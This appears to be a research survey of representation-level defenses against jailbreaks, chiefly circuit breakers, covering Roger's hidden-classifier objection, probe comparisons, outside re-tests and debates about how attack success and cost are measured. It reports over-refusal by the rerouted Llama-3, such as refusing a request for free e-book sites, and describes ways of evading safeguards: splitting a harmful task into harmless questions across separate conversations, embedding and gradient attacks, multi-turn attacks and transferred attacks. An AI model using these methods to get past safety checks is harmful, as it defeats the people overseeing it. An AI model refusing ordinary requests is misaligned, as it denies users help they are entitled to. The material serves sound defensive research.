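A long answer would help the defender a great deal if each token were an independent chance to catch the attack. If the defense had a 1% chance of reacting at each token of a harmful answer, the chance that it would never react over 500 tokens would be $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%.

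But the tokens of one answer share a context. If the preceding conversation has led the model into states that training didn't cover, the defense will probably miss the 400th token for the same reason it missed the first. In the extreme case, where the context alone determines whether the defense misses the whole answer, the chance of a miss stays at 99% however long the answer is. Real answers presumably fall between these cases. Zou and colleagues observed late interruptions on Mistral, so later tokens do give the defense some further chances.

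The defense also has many chances to make a mistake on a harmless answer. Suppose a probe stops an answer as soon as it flags one token. If it wrongly flags one harmless token in 1,000, and the errors are independent, it will stop 39% of harmless 500-token answers. To bring that down to 6.2%, the refusal rate that Zou and colleagues measured for the rerouted Llama-3, it could wrongly flag only about one token in 7,800. If the errors cluster in a few answers, the probe will stop fewer harmless answers, but its chances to catch an attack may cluster too.

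### Harm that the answer doesn't contain

A defense that acts on internal states can only respond to harm that those states reflect, and sometimes the harm depends on what a person does with the answer. Suppose 1,000 people send the same request for a function that encrypts files, and one of them wants it for ransomware. The model computes the same states for all of them, so no training could make it refuse only that person. The developer has to help everyone, help no one, or use information from outside the conversation. Zou and colleagues exclude such requests from their claim.

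The rerouted Llama-3 sometimes refuses even when a message makes its harmless purpose clear. When tbenthompson told it that a neighbor dealt drugs and liked guns and explosives, without asking for anything, it refused to help with illegal activities, whereas the original Llama-3 expressed concern. The rerouted model also refused a request for free e-book sites, which the original answered by describing Project Gutenberg. tbenthompson concluded that mentioning a suspicious concept was enough to trigger a refusal, which fits the model's many refusals on OR-Bench. In terms of the toy example, these messages have a high $a$ and a low $b$.

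An attacker can also divide a harmful task into harmless questions, ask them in separate conversations or of different models, and combine the answers. In the toy example, the attacker would get three answers that score 1 each and reach 3 only when added together. No state in any of the conversations is harmful, because the attacker assembles the harmful result outside the model. Filters that read text one conversation at a time have the same weakness. To catch this, a provider would have to examine many of a user's requests together, and it would still miss questions put to other companies' models.

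### The hidden-classifier objection

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher whom Zou and colleagues thank for feedback on their paper, questioned what rerouting does. In June 2024, he wrote that the only plausible interpretation he could see was that the model learns to classify text as harmful or harmless, and scrambles its own activations when it classifies the text as harmful.

The two training losses make this plausible, because a model can satisfy both only if it distinguishes harmful text from harmless text. The model therefore has, in effect, a harm classifier, even if no separate component does the classifying.

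If Roger is right, representation-level defenses share a weakness with image classifiers. An attacker can make an image classifier label a cat "guacamole" while leaving the cat in the picture. Likewise, an attacker can leave the harm in an answer and look for a context in which the hidden classifier counts the answer as harmless. Having to keep the harm doesn't prevent this, just as having to keep the cat recognizable didn't protect image classifiers.

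The best reply is that a language model has to write the answer as well as classify it. If the hidden classifier uses the same activations that the model needs to write harmful text, then disguising the harm should spoil the writing. An attack on an image classifier doesn't face this problem, because the classifier doesn't need to represent the cat correctly to output "guacamole". This reply's strength depends on how much the two sets of activations overlap. In the toy example they overlap only partly, since the output's harmfulness depends on both $a$ and $b$, but the classifier uses only $a$. The 100% ASR that Schwinn and Geisler reached shows that some inputs avoid the defense without spoiling the writing, although ordinary text may not be able to produce all of them.

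### Roger's forecasts and a reply

Roger also thought that if rerouting is effectively a classifier, an ordinary probe should work about as well. He gave probabilities for this and several other predictions.

| Forecast, June 2024 | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Within six months of the data's release, a well-made probe matches or beats circuit breakers | 70% | Roger judged it wrong in July 2024 |
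| Within a year, no lab uses anything closer to circuit breakers than to probes and adversarial training | 70% | Unclear |
| Within three months, someone finds good text jailbreaks for any open-source version of Cygnet | 80% | No clear test, since Cygnet's weights weren't public when Li and colleagues studied it |
| Within three months, someone finds good text jailbreaks for Cygnet through a public API | 50% | Apparently right, since red-teamers succeeded on 70.4% of requests by August 7 |
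| A particular change to GCG makes it about four times faster | 50% | Roger judged it wrong |

His two jailbreak forecasts at first covered whatever Gray Swan released. He later narrowed them to Cygnet because the paper had already shown that rerouting alone wasn't perfectly robust.

The forum user Dan H, who writes about the circuit-breaker paper as his own work, replied to Roger. He is almost certainly Dan Hendrycks, the paper's only author with that first name and initial. Roger's 80% puzzled him because it left a 20% chance that nobody would find a jailbreak in three months. He said that outcome would be the greatest advance in robustness ever, and that lasting even more than a day would be tremendous progress. He also said that his team had found a jailbreak by hand after about a week, and that people known for jailbreaking had found the model very hard to break. In an earlier comment,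 he had written that progress was extraordinarily slow in vision "but not necessarily for LLMs".

Roger and Dan H also disagreed about the record of this line of research. Roger pointed out that other researchers had greatly simplified RMU, the forerunner of rerouting, within days of its release, and that RMU changed the weights in only three of a model's 32 layers, so most of the harmful information remained. Dan H answered that the simpler version performed the same, but he agreed that RMU didn't completely remove the information. He said he had come to see it as closer to circuit-breaking, which puts an "internal tripwire" around a concept instead of deleting it. That description is more modest than the paper's own, which refers to removing a model's ability to produce harmful outputs, since an attacker may find a way around a tripwire.

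Some published evidence supports Roger's forecast about what labs would adopt. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, including Roger, tested probes as jailbreak detectors in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, and they needed almost no extra computation. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system that screens all traffic with a probe on Claude's activations and sends suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. One company's design doesn't show what every lab would adopt, and labs don't always publish how they defend their models.

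### Probes against rerouting

Dan H told Roger that he might test a detector that weekend and that he would be fine with a simpler method that got similar results. The following month, Zou and colleagues added a comparison with probes to their paper. They trained a linear probe and a small neural network with two hidden layers on the data they had used for rerouting. For Llama-3, the probes read the final layer at every token of the answer. Rerouting and the two probes each refused 6.2% of the harmless WildChat requests. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on Llama-3 in percent.

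| Attack | No added defense | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 12.4 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 8.3 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| TAP-T | 17.4 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| GCG | 44.5 | 11.6 | 9.1 | 2.5 |
| Embedding attack | 80.4 | 16.8 | 12.2 | 9.6 |
| Average | 32.6 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 3.1 |

Both probes stopped most of the otherwise successful attacks, but rerouting did better in every row, even though the comparison favored the probes. The attacks didn't take the probes into account, which Zou and colleagues acknowledge is an easier test, whereas GCG and the embedding attack ran against the rerouted model itself.

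Roger had warned that gradient attacks might struggle with a rerouted model for the superficial reason that scrambled activations are harder to optimize against. That could explain part of the gap for GCG and the embedding attack, but not the gap for plain requests (5.8% versus 1.2%) or TAP-T jailbreaks (6.2% versus 2.1%), because neither involves search against the defended model.

The results on Mistral were closer. The linear probe averaged 19.0%, the nonlinear probe 14.3% and rerouting 11.2%, but the nonlinear probe beat rerouting against human-written jailbreaks (5.2% against 6.8%) and the embedding attack (13.0% against 15.7%). An attack aimed at both the model and the probe would raise the probes' figures by an amount that the comparison doesn't measure.

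### What Roger conceded and what he still held

Roger spent a day experimenting with the released code and wrote that he had been mostly wrong about the predictions resolved so far. He thought the team had built its linear probes sensibly. A small error had given the probes less training data than rerouting, but he said that correcting it made no significant difference. The rerouted Llama-3 also handled new kinds of misuse better than he had expected, though he tried only about a dozen prompts. In the most excessive refusal he found, the model would not write a persuasive article in favor of a military draft, though it would write one against it.

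Roger had also predicted that attacks would work better with added material before the request than after it. In embedding attacks on 50 requests, the success rates for the two positions were 56% and 50%, a difference of three requests. Both rates are far above the 9.6% that Zou and colleagues reported. Roger attributed the gap to his reliance on an automatic judge, whose verdicts Zou and colleagues had checked by hand.

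One of Roger's observations fits the hidden-classifier view well. The paper presents circuit breakers as interrupting a model that has started to say something harmful, but in his tests the rerouted Llama-3 usually refused at once. He called it a surprisingly strong classifier of harmful prompts and couldn't explain why it was better than classifiers others had trained for that purpose. If much of the protection comes from recognizing harmful requests, the defender still has to worry about how attackers word them, which the argument about fixed harmful states was supposed to make unnecessary.

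Roger still expected probes to match rerouting if researchers put as much work into them as Zou and colleagues had put into their method. He had originally predicted that probes would match or beat circuit breakers, so a tie would have made him right, but he judged the forecast wrong long before the six months were up. He saw nothing special in rerouting beyond well-chosen settings that worked on more than one model. He wrote that he would be surprised if training a model to scramble its activations generalized better than training a classifier directly. He also still had doubts about Cygnet, though he now thought its results were more likely to be real.

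Rerouting may also have done better than a probe because it can adjust far more weights. A commenter suggested testing this by training a classifier with the same adapters as rerouting. The training would keep the loss that preserves harmless representations but replace the loss that pushes harmful ones away with a classification loss. Roger had quickly tried a classifier with adapters but without the preservation loss, and it did worse than a linear probe, perhaps because it overfitted the training data. If the proposed classifier matched rerouting under attacks aimed at each defense, rerouting's hidden classifier would account for all of its protection. If rerouting still did better, scrambling the activations would also be adding protection.

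## What the image and language-model cases share and where they differ

Each row of the table covers a defense that outside researchers attacked after its developers had tested it. A successful attack lowers the figure in the thermometer-encoding row, which is accuracy under attack, but raises the figures in the language-model rows, which are attack success rates (ASR).

| Case | Claimed robustness | Strongest original attack | Result after adaptation | Diagnosed cause | What remained |
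|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (images) | 50% accuracy | Gradient attack built for the encoding | 0% accuracy | Shattered gradients | No measurable gain |
| Detector on an inner layer (images) | Right on over 80% of images | Attack on classifier and detector together | Attack fools both | Detector learned traces of particular attacks | Attacker needs 34% more distortion, still invisible |
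| Rerouted Llama-3, embedding attack | 9.6% ASR | Embedding attack with plain gradient descent | 51.7% with one answer, 100% with up to 20 | Weak search, one answer scored | Nothing against this attack, but fewer successes for text attacks |
| Cygnet, human attackers | 0.0% ASR in nine of ten conditions | Embedding attack (7.9%) | 70.4% over several turns | Original tests used single messages | Unknown |
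| Latent adversarial training, human attackers | 0% to 6.8% ASR | Prefilling (6.8%) | 75.4% over several turns | Perhaps activations outside the training bound | Unknown |
| Circuit breakers, reinforcement-learning attack | 3.8% (Llama-3) or 9.8% (Mistral) average ASR | Embedding attack on Llama-3 (9.6%), PAIR on Mistral (23.3%) | 100% | Not established | Unknown |

In every case the headline figure depended on which attacks the developers had counted, and attackers got past the defense mostly with existing methods. The two fields differ in the last column. An undefended image classifier gets almost nothing right under a strong attack, so any accuracy that remains is due to the defense. A language model with ordinary refusal training already has some resistance, but three of the four language-model re-tests didn't run the same attack on an undefended model.

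### What counts as a break

Anyone can check a break of an image classifier by confirming that no pixel differs from the original by more than the budget, then running the classifier on the altered image. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) relies on this to test whether AI agents can break published image defenses. The score is the classifier's accuracy on the images an agent submits, and nobody has to judge how the agent made them. A developer's claim can be just as exact. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* offers a model sentence claiming 90% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access, a claim that a single set of images can refute.

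Researchers made the image problem exact by narrowing it to robustness within a perturbation budget, which Rando and colleagues describe as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general. A classifier that withstands all pixel changes of up to 8/255 might still fail on a rotated photograph.

"Harmful output" has no formal definition. To judge whether an attack had worked, early jailbreak studies searched answers for certain phrases. Most researchers now use another language model as the judge, but that model has no formal definition to apply either. Human judges have trouble too, since a non-expert can't tell whether dangerous instructions would work. Researchers also haven't agreed on which inputs count as attacks. For example, if someone pastes in harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful, but the person has learned nothing new.

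This makes it harder to show that a defense works, because the developer can't say which inputs it is supposed to hold for, and a low attack success rate may only mean that the judge missed successful attacks. It also makes it harder to show that a defense is broken, because the developer can reply, sometimes correctly, that the answer was useless, the attack was trivial or the judge was wrong.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) measured how far judges disagree. A classifier trained for the job caught 97.4% of harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Three chat models used as judges caught only 6% to 65% of harmful answers, though 81% to 94% of the answers they flagged were harmful. If 30 of 100 answers were harmful and these rates held, the trained classifier would give an ASR of 35%. The chat model that catches the most harmful answers would give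 between 21% and 24%, and the one that catches the fewest would give about 2%. Gao also attacked the trained classifier using its weights and reversed 21 of 30 confident, correct verdicts.

False alarms become a bigger problem as the number of tries grows. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and an attacker collects 100 harmless answers to each request. The chance of at least one false alarm per request is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. An evaluation that counts any flagged answer as a success would report a 63% ASR for an attack that never worked. In a comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), one attack that draws many samples had the highest reported ASR, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged answers that are really harmful).

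This is a reason to check the 100% figures in the table. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 randomly chosen answers and found one that the judge had wrongly called harmful, though the attack did succeed in other answers to the same request. Among 20 answers that the judge had cleared, three were harmful. Nasr and colleagues also checked their successful attacks by hand. These manual checks are the reason both results look sound.

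Language-model researchers could narrow their problem as image researchers did, for instance by allowing only attacks that add a prefix of fixed length. Rando and colleagues note that the field has largely avoided this option in favor of studying realistic attackers, and they would like to see more work on such formal sub-problems. Limiting the prefix would define which inputs are allowed, but someone would still have to judge the outputs.

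### What the attacker can reach

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker can compute gradients, test unlimited attacks in private and retrain the model. The developer can't patch copies already downloaded. Zou and colleagues released the rerouted Llama-3 and Mistral, so the white-box results apply directly to those two models. Those results are less informative about a hosted model that uses rerouting.

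A company that hosts its model sees every message, and it can limit queries, close accounts and change the model after an attack becomes public. Attackers who lack access to the model's gradients can try preparing an attack on an open model and transferring it to the hosted one. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) did this with GCG, using Qwen3-8B as a stand-in for a closed model. The transferred attack succeeded on 15% of requests.

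Transfer has worked even less well against rerouting. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) describes a model that writes GCG-style suffixes in bulk. Its developers optimized it against ordinary Llama-2, then used it on a version of Llama-2 they had rerouted with the published training code. With 200 suffixes per request, it succeeded on none of the 100 requests in their test set. On a larger set, it succeeded on 10 of 520. This is some of the better evidence that rerouting stops attackers who don't adapt to it, but it doesn't show whether rerouting stops those who do. The reinforcement-learning attack that reached 100% didn't need gradients either.

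Hosting makes a defense harder to study, though. Companies often patch a model against a specific attack soon after someone reports it, and they don't always announce the change. If the attack's success rate then falls from 60% to 5%, outsiders can't tell whether the model became more robust or the company blocked only that attack. Rando and colleagues worry that this secrecy, while protecting users in the short run, hides real weaknesses.

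If a hosted model is safe because the company bans people after a few dozen suspicious messages, its security comes from monitoring accounts. It would lose that protection if someone published or stole its weights. To learn what a representation-level defense contributes, researchers have to test it without the bans.

### One failure or a higher price

By the usual standard for image classifiers, a defense fails on an image if any permitted change to the image gives it a wrong label, however long the search took. *Obfuscated Gradients* uses this standard. So do Nasr and colleagues, except for defenses that would take more computation to break than current technology can provide, as good encryption does.

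Ehghaghi and colleagues take the opposite view and think a defender should give up on perfect robustness and raise "the adversarial cost floor high enough to deter realistic threat actors". They take the idea from classical computer security, which rates a system by its work factor, the effort needed to breach it. They cite the re-test by Nasr and colleagues in support, arguing that the original evaluations of those twelve defenses went wrong because they didn't account for the effort attacks require.

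Suppose a defense lowers an attacker's chance of success on each try from 10% to 0.5%. Assuming for simplicity that the tries are independent, the average number of tries per success rises from 10 to 200.

| Attacker's tries | Chance of any success, no defense | Chance of any success, with defense | Expected successes, no defense | Expected successes, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.5% | 22.2% | 5 | 0.25 |
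| 5,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 500 | 25 |

The defense stops most people who give up after 50 tries. It doesn't stop someone with 5,000 tries who needs one answer, although it would seriously slow down someone who needs hundreds. For comparisons like this, *TRACE* (2026) proposes a ratio that divides the average effort per request by the ASR to get the effort per success, then divides that by the same figure for the undefended model. In the example the ratio is 200/10, or 20, whether the attacker has 50 tries or 5,000, so a developer can't use it to determine which of the two the defense will stop.

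Account bans could limit an attacker who would otherwise get 5,000 tries to 50 tries per account. The attacker would then have a 22.2% chance of success with each account and would need four or five accounts on average. Whether this deters attackers depends on how easily they can open new accounts.

The example also assumes that the attacker starts from scratch each time, which is often wrong. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that works on a set share of the requests in a domain. Once an attacker has paid to find one, anyone can copy it for almost nothing, so the 200 tries are needed only once. The example could also be wrong in the other direction, because some requests may resist every try. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) allowed between 10 and 100 attempts per request and found that extra attempts eventually added little.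 Limiting attempts helped protect the stronger models a lot but the weaker ones hardly at all.

An increase in the computation an attack needs matters only if it applies to the attack that needs the least. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the computation needed to succeed on half of a set of HarmBench requests, with at most ten queries per request. They compared Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training. The attack that needed the least computation wraps requests in ready-made templates, and the computation it needed rose from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations, or 16%. GCG never succeeded on half of the requests against the original model, but it did against the safer one. An attacker who could choose between attacks would therefore need only 16% more computation.

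Measuring an attack's effort in computation can also make a model look harder to break than it is. The computation GCG needed rose 20 times between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models tested. But the larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each step takes roughly 14 times as much computation, and most of the increase comes from model size rather than extra steps. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) counts steps instead and gives a success less weight the more steps it took. The evaluator chooses the size of this penalty, and a different choice could reverse the ranking of two models.

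A weak attack can make a defense seem to require more effort to break than it does, just as it can make the ASR look too low. If an attack spends the same effort per request on two models, the TRACE ratio is one ASR divided by the other. Geisler and colleagues' figures for Llama-3 give rerouting a ratio of 17.5 against standard GCG (35% divided by 2%) but only 3.2 against GCG with their better objective (73% divided by 23%). Developers therefore need to test with an adaptive attack whether they claim a low ASR or an increase in the effort attackers need.

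The disagreement comes partly from the two sides having different settings in mind. *Obfuscated Gradients* considered a white-box attacker who works offline and unobserved, and for whom ten seconds of computing is negligible. That argument applies in full to a language model with public weights, but it is weaker for a hosted model, where the company can see every failed attempt. The kind of harm also matters. A 20-fold rise in cost could make a spam operation unprofitable, but it gives little protection against a patient attacker who needs only one answer to cause a catastrophe.

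*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) draws on a lesson from cybersecurity, that defenders can't stay ahead if new attacks need far fewer resources than new defenses. A defense that forces attackers to use more resources may therefore not be enough if replacing it takes even more.

### What past breaks predict

Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all 13 defenses they attacked, and Nasr and colleagues circumvented all 12 of theirs. These results can make a new defense look more likely to fail than it is, because researchers choose which defenses to attack. Suppose that 60 of 100 new defenses are flawed. Researchers pick the 20 that look weakest, find flaws in 18, and publish only those 18 attacks. The literature would then show 18 failures out of 18, although the true rate is 60%.

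Tramèr and colleagues picked defenses that had been accepted at three leading conferences and that each illustrated a different idea. They reported on every defense they picked, so they didn't hide failed attacks. They may still have favored defenses that looked breakable, and they say they dropped near-duplicates that they "believed would fail in identical situations". Nasr and colleagues chose their twelve defenses to cover a wide range of techniques, so their sample isn't random either.

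Incentives probably add to the bias. According to Carlini and colleagues, academics don't usually regard breaking a single defense as a research contribution, so attack papers tend to break many at once. A failed attack would presumably be even harder to publish. They count over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later work showed to be ineffective. Their search, which was deliberately broad, found 1,652 papers that might propose a defense. They narrowed these to 211 clearly distinct defenses with public code, and got 46 to run. Most published defenses have probably never had a serious outside test. Automated attackers could eventually try every defense that runs, which would remove much of the selection. The best agent in the 2025 benchmark succeeded on 21% of the real-world defenses, but that figure mostly reflects the agents of the time.

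Two image studies are less affected by selection bias. *Obfuscated Gradients* covered all nine unproven white-box defenses at one conference, and seven failed. If we treat the nine as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 40% to 97%. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* ran AutoAttack on models from 35 defenses. In 48 of 49 cases, accuracy was lower than the developers had reported. The drop was more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. These are minimum figures, because AutoAttack isn't adapted to any particular defense.

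A new defense's reported score will very likely fall when outsiders test it, but a collapse is much less certain. The kind of defense and the quality of its first evaluation both help predict whether the score will collapse. The two defenses whose claims held up in 2018 combined adversarial training with a strong evaluation. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) names only adversarial training and certified defense as kinds of image defense that withstand adaptive attacks. A certified defense comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the label, though that size is typically too small to cover even changes people can't see.

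The record for representation-level defenses of language models is short and even more selective. Outsiders re-tested rerouting, Cygnet, latent adversarial training and JBShield, and each time found a much higher ASR than the developers had reported, though they sometimes used multi-turn attacks. If developers report a near-zero ASR for a new defense of this kind against a fixed set of attacks, that figure will probably rise a good deal when others re-test it. The record is a poor guide to how much protection will remain, because few of the re-tests included an undefended model for comparison.
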